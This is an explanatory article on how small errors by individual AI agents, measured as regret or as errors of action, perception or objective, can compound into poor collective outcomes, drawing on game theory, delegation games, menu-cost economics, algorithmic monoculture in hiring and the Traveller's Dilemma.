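# How small errors by individual AI agents can add up to bad collective outcomes

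## What counts as a small error and as a bad collective outcome

A multi-agent system is a setting in which several decision-makers, whether people, companies or computer programs, act in the same environment, so that what each one gets depends on what the others do. A long-standing result in game theory, the mathematics of such settings, is that agents who each choose perfectly for themselves can still reach an outcome that is poor for all of them. When agents choose almost perfectly, their small errors may stay small when added up across the group, or the group may lose far more than any one agent's error would suggest. Which happens depends on the game and the kind of error.

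A trained AI agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is an approximation, because training improves its scores but rarely reaches the exact optimum. Many such agents now share markets, networks and teams. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned that errors which are acceptable in isolation could compound in networks of agents, and noted that developers were nonetheless building and testing their systems in isolation.

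### Two drivers and two roads

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of strategies for each, and a rule that gives every agent a payoff or cost for each combination of strategies. An agent playing a pure strategy takes one action with certainty, while an agent playing a mixed strategy chooses randomly among actions with fixed probabilities.

*Selfish Routing and Price of Anarchy* (Feige, 2024) gives a small example. Two drivers travel between the same two points, and each can choose between two roads. The first road takes 2 minutes regardless of traffic. The second takes 1 minute for a lone driver and 2 minutes each if both use it.

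A best response is the action that gives an agent its highest payoff, or lowest cost, given what the others do. If the other driver is on the first road, the best response is the second road, which takes 1 minute. If the other driver is on the second road, both roads take 2 minutes and either is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which every agent is playing a best response. In this game's pure-strategy equilibria, the drivers either split up or both take the second road. Both taking the first road is not an equilibrium, since either driver could save a minute by switching to the second.

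The social cost is the sum of all agents' costs (some papers use the average), and welfare is the equivalent measure for payoffs. The drivers spend 3 minutes in total if they split up and 4 if they crowd onto the second road. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, here 4/3. This ratio can be larger with more drivers. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) describes a four-driver network in which one equilibrium has a social cost of 4, the lowest possible, and another has a social cost of 10.

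None of these drivers makes a mistake. Game theorists allow for mistakes by loosening the definition of equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount or fraction ε by changing its own strategy. Every exact equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, and a larger ε admits more states. As ε grows, the worst of these states can therefore only get worse, and the best can only get better.

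### Four kinds of error

The number ε in that definition limits regret, which is how much payoff an agent loses by not playing its best response to what the others do. Regret measures how much a mistake hurts the agent that makes it, but not how often the agent makes mistakes or why.

An agent makes an action error when it does something other than what its strategy prescribes. These errors are measured by how often they occur. The economist Reinhard Selten built a theory on such errors. According to Econlib, each player assumes a small probability that someone's hand will tremble, and an equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if it survives small probabilities of such slips.

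Perception errors come earlier, in the information an agent acts on. In *The Price of Uncertainty* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2009), each agent sees costs that are wrong by a factor of at most 1+ε in either direction, and responds perfectly to those wrong costs. One example is a scheduler that estimates a machine's speed with an imperfect clock. The paper uses the same model for costs that really do fluctuate a little, because the effect on behaviour is the same. Very small errors of this kind can be harmless simply because costs are whole numbers. In *consensus games*, each agent chooses one of two colours, and its cost is the number of its neighbours in a network who chose the other. *Price of Uncertainty for Consensus Games* (2025) points out that with n agents, an ε much below 1/n cannot change any agent's count.

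An objective error is a small difference between what an agent pursues and what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) or the group wants. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats it as a welfare gap, where the function the agent optimises differs from the principal's welfare. Such an error can do harm even when only one AI is involved. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing over every decision to an AI is rational only if its values match the principal's almost perfectly. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational even with moderate misalignment, provided the AI has a large enough advantage in what it knows or what it can do.

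The four measures can easily give different values for the same agent. Suppose the first road takes 1.98 minutes instead of 2, and the other driver is on the second road. A navigation system that overestimates the first road's travel time by 2% has a perception error of 2%, but it will pick the second road every day, so its action error is 100% when measured against the rule "take the faster road". Its regret is 0.02 minutes, about 1% of the trip.

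A system with perfect sensors might turn onto a closed mountain road one day in a thousand and take 2,002 minutes for a 2-minute trip. Its action error is 0.1%, but its average regret is 2 minutes a day, which doubles the average journey time. A system with no regret measured in minutes can also serve its passenger badly. If the passenger gets carsick on the first road and would gladly travel ten minutes longer to avoid it, the system serves them poorly by taking that road to save 0.02 minutes. Readers therefore need to know which quantity the 1% refers to before they can interpret a claim that agents are "within 1% of optimal".

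### Three ways to measure ε

Even regret alone has three definitions in use. The additive definition, used in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), requires each agent's payoff to be within ε of its best-response payoff. The multiplicative definition, used for routing in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008), requires an agent's cost to be at most (1+ε) times what any other choice would cost it. The range-based definition, from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), holds the other agents' actions fixed and sets ε to the agent's shortfall from its best possible payoff, as a fraction of the difference between its best and worst possible payoffs.

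In every row below, a driver makes the same mistake of sharing the original first road with the other driver, which takes 2 minutes when a 1-minute option was available.

| Change to the example | Additive ε | Multiplicative ε | Range-based ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every trip includes an unavoidable extra 98 minutes | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Costs in seconds, not minutes | 60 | 1 | 1 |
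| A third road exists that takes 101 minutes | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Additive ε changes with the unit of measurement, so theorists usually rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 first. But one extreme outcome anywhere in the game then stretches the scale and makes every ordinary mistake look small. Multiplicative ε doesn't depend on the unit, but a large unavoidable loss will hide a large avoidable one. Christodoulou and colleagues still prefer it, because agents' travel times in a road network differ widely and the price of anarchy is itself a ratio. Daskalakis (2013), in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, compares a poker player who is making $1 million and could make $1.1 million with one who is losing $100,000 and could break even. The additive gap is $100,000 in both cases, but it is debatable whether the two players have equally strong reasons to change their play.

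Range-based ε stays the same when the unit changes or a fixed charge is added to every option, but it doesn't measure the stakes. An agent that picks the worse of two options scores the maximum error of 1 whether it loses a cent or a fortune. Adding one terrible option that nobody would choose also brings the score of every other mistake close to zero.

All three versions share another gap, because they constrain an agent's average payoff but not the individual actions behind it. Anbalagan, Norin and colleagues (2013) note in *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* that an agent in an ε-equilibrium may put some probability on an action arbitrarily far from a best response. Daskalakis also notes that a very bad action barely changes the average if its probability is small enough. This may not matter to the agent, but it may matter a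 good deal to anyone sharing the road when the agent takes the bad action.

A stricter notion, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, closes the gap by requiring every action an agent uses at all to be within ε of the best. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* gives a way to turn an ordinary ε-equilibrium into a well-supported one, but with a weaker guarantee, because the new ε is proportional to √ε times the number of agents. Ignoring constants, ten agents with an ε of 0.0001 would end up with an ε of 0.1.

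### Ordinary inefficiency and amplification

If an agent acts alone in an environment that does not react to it, and its overall result is within ε of the best it could achieve, it loses at most ε by definition. A hundred such agents that never affect one another lose at most 100ε in total. This bound is the benchmark for what follows, but it is no longer guaranteed when agents interact, because regret compares an agent's payoff with what it could have had while the others stayed as they were, and the others may themselves be doing something harmful.

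But a group can get a bad result without any agent making an error. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response to both cooperation (5 against 3) and defection (1 against 0), so exact optimisers both defect and get a total of 2 when they could have had 6. Neither has made an error that could be amplified. If one of them cooperated by accident, it would get 0 instead of 1, but the total would rise from 2 to 5.

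Losses like this one, which perfectly rational agents would suffer anyway, are ordinary inefficiency. Sourbut and colleagues construct games with two agents and two actions in which both agents optimise exactly and each wants what its principal wants, but welfare at the only equilibrium is still close to the lowest possible.

Amplification is the ratio of the collective loss beyond that of an exact equilibrium to the agents' own errors. In the example of the two drivers, a small change in travel time can turn ordinary inefficiency into amplification. When the first road takes exactly 2 minutes, both drivers taking the second road is an equilibrium, and the extra minute this adds to their total travel time is ordinary inefficiency. If the first road takes 1.98 minutes instead, both drivers make a small mistake by taking the second road, each with a regret of 0.02 minutes. In the only exact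 equilibria in pure strategies, the drivers now split up, and their total travel time is 2.98 minutes. Compared with that total, regrets that add up to 0.04 minutes have raised travel time by 1.02 minutes, about 25 times as much.

However, the damage attributed to small errors depends on which exact equilibrium is used as the baseline. The shortened game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each driver takes the second road with probability 0.98 and the expected total is 3.96. The crowded state is worse than that equilibrium by only 0.04, exactly the sum of the regrets, so there is no amplification relative to this baseline. A claim that small errors did great damage is therefore weaker if another exact equilibrium was nearly as bad.

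### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues combine these pieces in one model of AI systems acting on people's behalf. In a delegation game, each principal hands its decisions to one agent, and only the agents act. The same actions have two sets of payoffs, one for what the agents pursue and one for what the principals want. The difference between the two is objective error, which they call a lack of individual alignment. An agent's individual capability is 1−ε, with ε in the range-based sense. Collective capability measures how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium that their individual capabilities allow, whether through communication, commitments, norms, institutions or any other means.

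In the paper's example, two autonomous vehicles choose between a motorway worth 6 to each vehicle and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both choose the beach road, each loses 2. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other vehicle does, so exact optimisers both take it and get 3 each. The best achievable average is 4, with one vehicle on each road, so the ordinary inefficiency is 1.

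In this game, a vehicle with range-based error ε takes the beach road with probability ε. If both vehicles do so independently, average welfare is 3 + 2ε − 5ε². At ε = 0.1 this is 3.15, slightly better than error-free play, because a vehicle that strays onto the beach road relieves the congestion. Average welfare falls below the equilibrium value of 3 only when ε exceeds 0.4. The game therefore has a real collective loss, but no amplification for errors up to that size. In other games, an arbitrarily small ε is enough to ruin a perfect outcome.

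The paper's main theorem keeps these sources of loss apart. Write W* for the best average welfare the agents could reach, W(0) for that of their worst exact equilibrium and W(ε) for that of their worst ε-equilibrium. The principals' shortfall from their own best outcome is then at most the sum of

- a term for objective error, which is zero when every agent wants what its principal wants;
- W(0) − W(ε), the extra loss that the agents' imperfect responses make possible;
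- W* − W(0), the ordinary inefficiency, reduced according to the agents' collective capability;
- a remainder, which arises when the agents' payoffs weight the parties differently from the principals' payoffs.

(A scaling factor converts the two middle terms from the agents' payoffs into the principals'.) Errors are amplified when W(0) − W(ε) is disproportionately large relative to ε. The theorem gives an upper bound built on worst cases, so a large W(0) − W(ε) means that nearly optimal agents could do that badly, but not necessarily that they will. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy coordination is in such small games.

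Estimating ε for real agents is harder than defining it. Estimating alignment only requires comparing two sets of payoffs over observed outcomes, but estimating capability requires knowing what the agent could have obtained by acting differently. An agent of fixed ability may never produce the better or worse outcomes that would reveal this. In the paper's simulations, capability estimates were therefore much less accurate than alignment estimates.

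## Why an error that is cheap for one agent can be costly for the group

The two drivers did each other a lot of damage with small regrets because their roads took nearly the same time. Many decisions have no such near-tie, because the agent is setting a quantity, such as a price, an order size or a sending rate. Small regrets can still do disproportionate damage in these decisions, because a small move away from the agent's best choice hardly changes its own payoff, while the effect on everyone else grows in proportion to the move.

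Suppose 100 programs share a network, and each chooses a nonnegative amount of traffic x to send. A program's payoff is −(x − 1)² minus 0.1 times the total that the other 99 send. Its best choice is 1 whatever the others do, so the game has exactly one equilibrium to use as a baseline. Each program's payoff there is −9.9.

If every program sends 1.1 instead of 1, each has a regret of only 0.01, because that is what it would gain (0.1²) by going back to 1 alone. But each program also loses 0.99 because the other 99 together send 9.9 more than before. Its total loss is 1.00, a hundred times its regret.

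### The flat optimum

If an agent's payoff is a smooth function of its action and the best action lies strictly inside the permitted range, the slope of the payoff at that action is zero. A small error of size δ therefore lowers the agent's payoff by about cδ², where c depends on how sharply the payoff curves. The slope of the other agents' payoffs need not be zero at that point, so the effect on them is about Eδ, where E is the total effect on others of one extra unit of the action. Economists call this an envelope argument. If the agent's regret (the payoff it loses through the error) is ε, the error is about √(ε/c), so the harm to the group grows with the square root of regret.

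In the network, c is 1 and E is 9.9, so each program loses δ² + 9.9δ when they all make the same error.

| Error δ | Regret per program | Loss per program | Loss divided by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0991 | 991 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0099 | 9,901 |

The group's loss shrinks to zero as each program's regret does, but more slowly, so the ratio in the last column has no upper limit. If error is measured by δ instead of by regret, the ratio stays close to 9.9 in every row. Cutting the group's loss to a tenth requires cutting each program's regret to about a hundredth. This is a problem in practice because a developer who tests one program by its own payoff sees a shortfall of 0.01 and has little reason to fix it.

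The network loses more from ordinary inefficiency than from the errors. If all the programs sent nothing, each would get −1 instead of −9.9, so each loses 8.9 before anyone makes a mistake. Both losses arise because each program ignores the loss of 9.9 that each unit of its traffic causes the others. In smooth games generally, if an equilibrium is already the best point for the group and is not at the edge of the permitted range, total welfare is flat there too, so small errors reduce it only by an amount of order δ². This is true of a team whose members all receive the same payoff and have found its peak. Away from the edge of the range, losses proportional to δ therefore occur only at an equilibrium that the group could already improve on.

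They also need errors in the harmful direction. If every program sends 0.9 by mistake, each one gains 0.98.

### Firms that leave their prices alone

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made the argument in 1985 to explain how almost rational behaviour could produce business cycles. In their model, firms set their own prices and wages. When the money supply changes, some firms adjust both perfectly and the rest leave them unchanged. Akerlof and Yellen called the second group near-rational because their loss is proportional to the square of the shock, which is very small when the shock is small. The effect on output and employment, however, is proportional to the shock itself.

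The model works only if each firm's profit varies smoothly with its own price and wage. Akerlof and Yellen therefore assumed that each firm sells a somewhat distinctive product, so a price that is slightly too high drives away only a few customers. They also assumed that better-paid workers work harder, so a slightly wrong wage costs the firm little. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm charging slightly more than its rivals would lose all its customers, so it would have a strong reason to correct its mistake.

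*Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* (Mankiw, 1985) makes a parallel argument about a single monopoly. The firm sets its price in advance and must pay a small "menu cost" (new catalogues, new price tags) to change it. If demand then falls by 1%, the old price is about 1% too high. When a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2%, keeping the old price costs the firm about 0.01% of its profit but lowers the combined surplus of the firm and its customers by about 0.7%. The total loss is over 200 times the firm's own. When customers are much more sensitive, so that a 1% rise reduces sales by 10%, the total loss is 23 times the firm's own. A firm that keeps its old price to avoid the menu cost may be acting rationally, but these losses are the same as if it hadn't noticed that demand fell.

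### Where the argument weakens

Suppose the network programs' own payoff had a sharp peak, −|x − 1| instead of −(x − 1)². Sending 1.1 would then lower a program's own payoff by 0.1 and the others' combined payoff by 0.99, and the ratio of loss to regret would be 10.9 for an error of any size. Others would still suffer most of the harm, but the agent's own share would stay the same as the error shrinks.

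A limit on the action has a similar effect. If the network capped each program at 0.8, every program would send 0.8 and would still gain by sending more. Falling short of the cap by δ would lower a program's payoff by 0.4δ + δ², so the effect on others would be at most about 25 times its regret. Errors at a limit can also go only one way. Here a program can only send too little, which helps the group.

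The argument depends mainly on the premise that effects on others don't cancel, but in Mankiw's model they may well cancel over time. A monopoly's price is already too high for the public good, so when demand unexpectedly rises and the firm doesn't change its price, output moves closer to the ideal and welfare can rise.

Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, worked out what is left once good and bad shocks are averaged. The effects proportional to the shock average to zero, and the remaining private and social losses are both proportional to its variance. The social loss is still larger, since one firm's rigid price makes total demand fluctuate more and every firm suffers from that. Ball and Romer's ratio of social to private loss is

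R = (γη − η + 1)² / [η(η − 1)(γ − 1)²],

where η is the percentage fall in a firm's sales when its price rises by 1%, and γ measures how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant (both are above 1). R has no upper limit as either number approaches 1. For values that Ball and Romer considered plausible, η = γ = 5, it is only 1.4. With η = γ = 2 it is 4.5, and it takes something like η = 2 and γ = 1.1 to reach 72.

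So the large ratios in the 1985 papers apply to a single bad shock, not to the average loss. The same is true of the network. If all 100 programs err together, by +0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, each loses 1.00 or gains 0.98. Each program's average loss is 0.01, no more than its own regret.

### Independent and shared errors

Averages don't show how much the group's results swing, which depends on whether the agents err together. Suppose each of 100 programs has an error of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical size (the standard deviation) of their sum is 0.1 × √100 = 1. If all the programs make the same error, the size of the sum is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Each unit of extra traffic lowers the other programs' combined payoff by 9.9, so the group's total payoff typically swings by 9.9 with independent errors and by 99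 with shared ones. With n programs, the swing grows in proportion to √n if the errors are independent and to n if they are shared. Every program's regret is 0.01 in both cases, so the two groups can't be distinguished by measuring regret.

Correlation also changes the average loss when the loss grows faster than the error. Suppose the network operator's loss equals the square of the gap between total traffic and the planned 100. The expected loss is 1 if the programs err independently and 100 if they err together.

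Real errors usually fall between these extremes. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the summed error is nδ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so in a large enough group even a weak correlation adds more to the variance than the independent noise does. With 100 programs and a correlation of only 0.1, the typical sum is 3.3, compared with 1 under independence. With 10,000 programs it is 316, compared with 10.

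Independence also does not reduce bias. If each program's error averages +0.02 units, then 100 programs together send 2 units too much on average, and 10,000 send 200 too much.

AI systems have obvious reasons to make the same errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that hiring algorithms tend to learn from overlapping datasets and receive similar information about candidates. But human recruiters also share biases, such as overrating attractive applicants, so switching from people to software doesn't necessarily turn independent errors into shared ones.

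### A shared algorithm that is better for each firm and worse for both

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared tool can leave a group worse off even when it is more accurate than whatever it replaces. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and neither can see the candidates' true values. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available, and welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

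If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. The theorem depends on two conditions.

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent and equally accurate rankings have different people at the top, the top person on either list is better on average than the second person on the same list.
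- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

When both conditions hold, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would do better if they both used their own evaluators.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, because an independent ranking gives it a good first choice when it hires second. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm does equally well with either tool. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does as well as a firm using an evaluator against a competitor using the algorithm. But a firm using an evaluator does better when its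 competitor also uses one, because the evaluator makes the competitor weaker. Both firms would therefore gain if both went back to human evaluation. If the algorithm improves slightly more, it becomes strictly the better choice for each firm, but most of the gain from both switching back would remain.

A firm's misjudgement of candidates is a kind of perception error, and adopting the algorithm reduces it. Each firm is playing a best response, so its choice of tool involves no regret. The loss is therefore ordinary inefficiency, as in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than amplification. Making the members of a group more accurate one at a time can leave the group worse off.

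Sharing an algorithm does harm only in a middle range of accuracy. A nearly perfect algorithm does no damage when shared, because it leads both firms to the best candidates. The harm also depends on the form of the noise. It can always occur under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the list from the top by repeated random draws weighted towards better candidates, sharing has no effect. With one common type of noise and 15 candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case where a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one.

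The losses in their worked examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed noise, welfare can be about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

### How bad a shared algorithm can be

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss for any number of firms and ranking sources. The price of anarchy is at most 2, meaning that any equilibrium achieves at least half the welfare of the best choice of sources. This holds if no candidate has negative value and if, whatever the rest of the ranking looks like, every source is at least as likely to put a pair of candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

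Each person whom the firms would hire under the best choice of sources has, in equilibrium, either been hired already or is still available when their firm's turn comes. If those already hired account for at least half of the total value, the equilibrium is at least half as good as the best choice. Otherwise, those still available account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the source it would use under the best choice and do at least as well, on average, as hiring its person from this group. No firm wants to switch, so together the firms must already be getting more than half of the best total.

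The bound can't be improved, but the example that reaches it shows little about the effect of sharing. In that example, one candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost 1, and a vast number are worth nothing. Every firm chooses a shared source that always ranks the best candidate first, and the second good candidate goes unnoticed. A different source that places both somewhere near the top would nearly double welfare, even though every firm would be sharing that source too.

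The assumption about pairs matters more. Without it, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A weaker version lets a source be somewhat more likely to reverse a pair than to order it correctly, as long as the right order is at least 1 − b times as likely as the wrong one. The bound is then 1 + 1/(1 − b)², which is about 2.2 for b = 0.1 and 5 for b = 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues mention bias in language models as a reason to expect violations of the original assumption.

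Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Hedden have since argued that critics overstate the danger. The strongest case against monoculture that the two discuss is a theorem by Peng and Garg, in which many firms use equally accurate algorithms with independent errors. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1, whereas a single imperfect algorithm keeps making its mistakes. But the theorem assumes that very large errors are rare. With enough of them, the result reverses, and hiring by many independent algorithms approaches random selection.

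Hedden and Raghavan also object that a single algorithm can pool everyone's information. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates have values with a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single algorithm with one firm's information did worst. By the √n rule, averaging 100 independent estimates cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.05. The harm in monoculture then comes from the information lost when everyone relies on one estimate. A vendor might not pay to collect and combine separate data from a hundred firms, though, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that doing so may not be practical.

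Field evidence shows that hiring decisions made with one vendor's tools are correlated. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from the vendor pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. They also had the vendor's models score a sample of applicants for jobs they hadn't applied for. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce.

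That contrast is weaker evidence of shared *errors* than it looks. The experimenters made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so even accurate judges would tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, so they can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared good judgement or estimate the welfare lost.

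## Games in which an arbitrarily small error can ruin the outcome

The 100 network programs lost far more than their own regrets, but training each of them better would eventually have made the group's loss negligible. This isn't guaranteed in every game. Sourbut and colleagues proved that for any limit ε on each agent's regret, however small, there is a game whose only exact equilibrium is ideal for everyone but which also has an ε-equilibrium close to the worst possible outcome.

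### A nearly worthless state with almost no regret

Two agents each choose A, B or C. The table shows an agent's own payoff and applies to both of them.

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B | 0 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent gets a higher payoff from playing A than from B or C, whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play A. Each then gets 1, the highest payoff in the table, so this equilibrium is efficient.

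If both agents play B, each gets 0.00099. Each could get 0.001 by switching to A alone, so its regret is 0.00001. The worst it could get is 0, by playing C, so its regret is 1% of the range of payoffs available to it. This makes the outcome an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. Each agent gets 0.99901 less than in the exact equilibrium, a loss about 100,000 times its regret.

The same proof works for any ε between 0 and 1 if we replace 0.001 in the table with a small positive number x, and 0.00099 with (1 − ε)x. A is still the best action in every column, so both agents playing A is still the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent 1. If both play B, each gets εx less than it would by playing A, which is a fraction ε of the range x. Welfare is then (1 − ε)x, which we can bring as close to zero as we like by choosing a small enough x.

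Sourbut and colleagues' proof uses only A and B, and it measures the shortfall as a fraction of the best payoff. That doesn't fit their range-based definition of ε, under which the worse of two actions always has the maximum error of 1. In the two-action game, an agent with a range-based ε of 0.01 could play B at most 1% of the time, and average welfare could not fall below 0.98. Adding C, which nobody would play, repairs the proof because C is much worse than A or B. Under the other two definitions, the result holds even without C, because an agent in the bad state still has an additive regret of 0.00001 and a payoff within about 1% of its best.

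The game in the lemma depends on the size of the error. In any fixed game with finitely many actions, the ε-equilibria approach the exact equilibria as ε shrinks, so the loss eventually vanishes. In the game above, it vanishes abruptly. At ε = 0.01, both agents can play B all the time in an ε-equilibrium, but at ε = 0.005, each agent plays A at least 99% of the time in every ε-equilibrium. Better training would therefore solve the problem in this game, but a developer who doesn't know the payoffs can't tell how small the error must be. Approximation-stable games, in which every ε-equilibrium lies near one exact equilibrium, limit this kind of damage.

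### Would agents ever get there?

One objection is that the agents would first have to reach the bad state, which would be hard in this game. An agent that considers the other's three actions equally likely expects 0.334 from A and only 0.00066 from B. Even two agents already playing B would soon stop doing so if they experimented. If the other agent tries A one time in a hundred, A yields 0.01099 on average and B yields 0.00098. The shortfall from playing B rises from 1% of the range to 91%, so a 1% action error by one agent is enough for the other to learn which action is better.

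Agents may still come to play B by another route and then have very little incentive to switch. For example, B may once have had a high payoff, and both agents learned to play it and stopped experimenting before a change in their environment made it nearly worthless. A's advantage is now 0.00001. If random noise in the payoffs has a standard deviation of 0.001, an agent would have to try each action about 80,000 times before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

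The objection shows that the lemma is not a forecast and that modest experimentation protects agents in this game. The reply shows that agents who rarely experiment can stay in a bad state for a long time, but not that agents often end up in one. Estimating how often they do would require a model of how they learn and how their environment changes.

### The Traveller's Dilemma

Small errors can also have the opposite effect. In *The Traveler's Dilemma*, published in Scientific American, the economist Kaushik Basu describes a game he invented in 1994 to challenge narrow ideas of rational behaviour. An airline loses two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller, separately, to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, it pays both that amount. If they differ, it pays the lower claimant $2 more than the lower claim and the higher claimant $2 less than the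 lower claim.

If both travellers claim 100, each gets 100. A traveller who claims 99 instead gets 99 + 2 = 101, and no other claim pays more than 100. So neither can gain more than 1, or 1% of their payoff, by changing their claim.

But exact optimisers would claim 99 to gain that 1. If each expects the other to claim 99, each does better by claiming 98, and the same reasoning applies at every common claim above 2. Unequal claims aren't an equilibrium either, because the higher claimant would gain 2 by matching the lower. At (2, 2), a traveller who claims more gets 0, so neither wants to change. (2, 2) is the only equilibrium, even when travellers can choose their claims at random, and it pays each of them 2 when they could have had 100 each.

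This loss of 98 each is ordinary inefficiency. Two travellers who ignore gains of 1 or less can avoid it entirely, but they won't necessarily. At every common claim from 3 to 100, the most a traveller can gain by undercutting is 1, so both claiming 3 and both claiming 100 are ε-equilibria.

### Nearly perfect objectives

The same payoffs show how much damage a small error in objectives can do when agents optimise perfectly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses the quality of its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about the quality of the service. Each agent cares about that too, but gets a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equally good.

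In their example, quality runs from 0 to 7. If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 lowers the quality of the service by 1 but gets 10. The agents undercut each other just as the travellers do, and in the only equilibrium the service has quality 0. The bonus of 4 is more than half of this scale, but the result is the same if quality runs from 0 to 98, where the bonus is about 4% of the scale. By adding more levels, the designers could make the agents' objectives as close to perfect as they liked without improving the outcome.

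How much of this loss comes from the objective error depends on the baseline. If both agents cared only about the service, every pair of equal qualities would be an equilibrium, including (0, 0), since neither agent could improve the service alone. The objective error therefore removes all the good equilibria but doesn't make the worst one worse. This changes the price of stability, which is the same ratio as the price of anarchy but for the best equilibrium. The bad equilibria of the perfectly aligned agents were also fragile. Choosing 7 would never hurt an agent and would help whenever the other also chose a high quality, so only (7, 7) survives Selten's test of small trembles.

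Conitzer and Oesterheld also offer an interpretation in which neither agent's objective contains an error. Each agent perfectly serves one group of people, and the two groups want slightly different things, so the whole loss is ordinary inefficiency. Sourbut and colleagues interpret the game this second way. They show that as the number of actions grows, the agents' payoffs can become almost identical while the welfare lost at the only equilibrium approaches the maximum possible.

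Whether a traveller gains by undercutting depends on how large the bonus is compared with the smallest possible step between claims, not with the whole range of claims. If the airline accepted only claims in multiples of 5, a traveller who undercut 100 would have to claim 95 or less and would get at most 97. Both travellers claiming 100 would be an exact equilibrium, but so would both claiming any lower permitted amount.

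### How mistakes can rescue the travellers

Suppose one traveller claims 2 on 95% of trips but makes an action error on the other 5% and picks a claim at random from the whole range. If the second traveller also claims 2, their average payoff is 2.10. If they claim 96 instead, they get nothing on trips without an error but an average of about 49 when the first traveller errs, for an overall average of 2.45. The best responses are 96 and 97, so a perfectly rational traveller would make a very high claim because the other is slightly unreliable. Even two travellers who always claimed at random would average 34.5 each, about 17 times what they would get in equilibrium.

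Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, modelled this effect in a large population where claims that earn more become more common. Without random changes, the claim of 2 takes over whatever the size of the bonus. But if each newcomer has some probability q of making a random claim instead of copying an existing one, the most common claim can stay above 2. They estimated from a numerical fit that this happens when the bonus is less than about 50√q, so q must be above about 0.16% for a bonus of 2 and about 16% for a bonus of 20.

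The errors also have to be large enough. In a second model, with 100 players, random changes raised or lowered a player's claim by up to a fixed amount. When that amount was small, the players kept undercutting one another until they reached the lowest claim. When the changes were frequent and could be large, a few players made high claims at the same time and earned far more than the rest, so their high claims spread.

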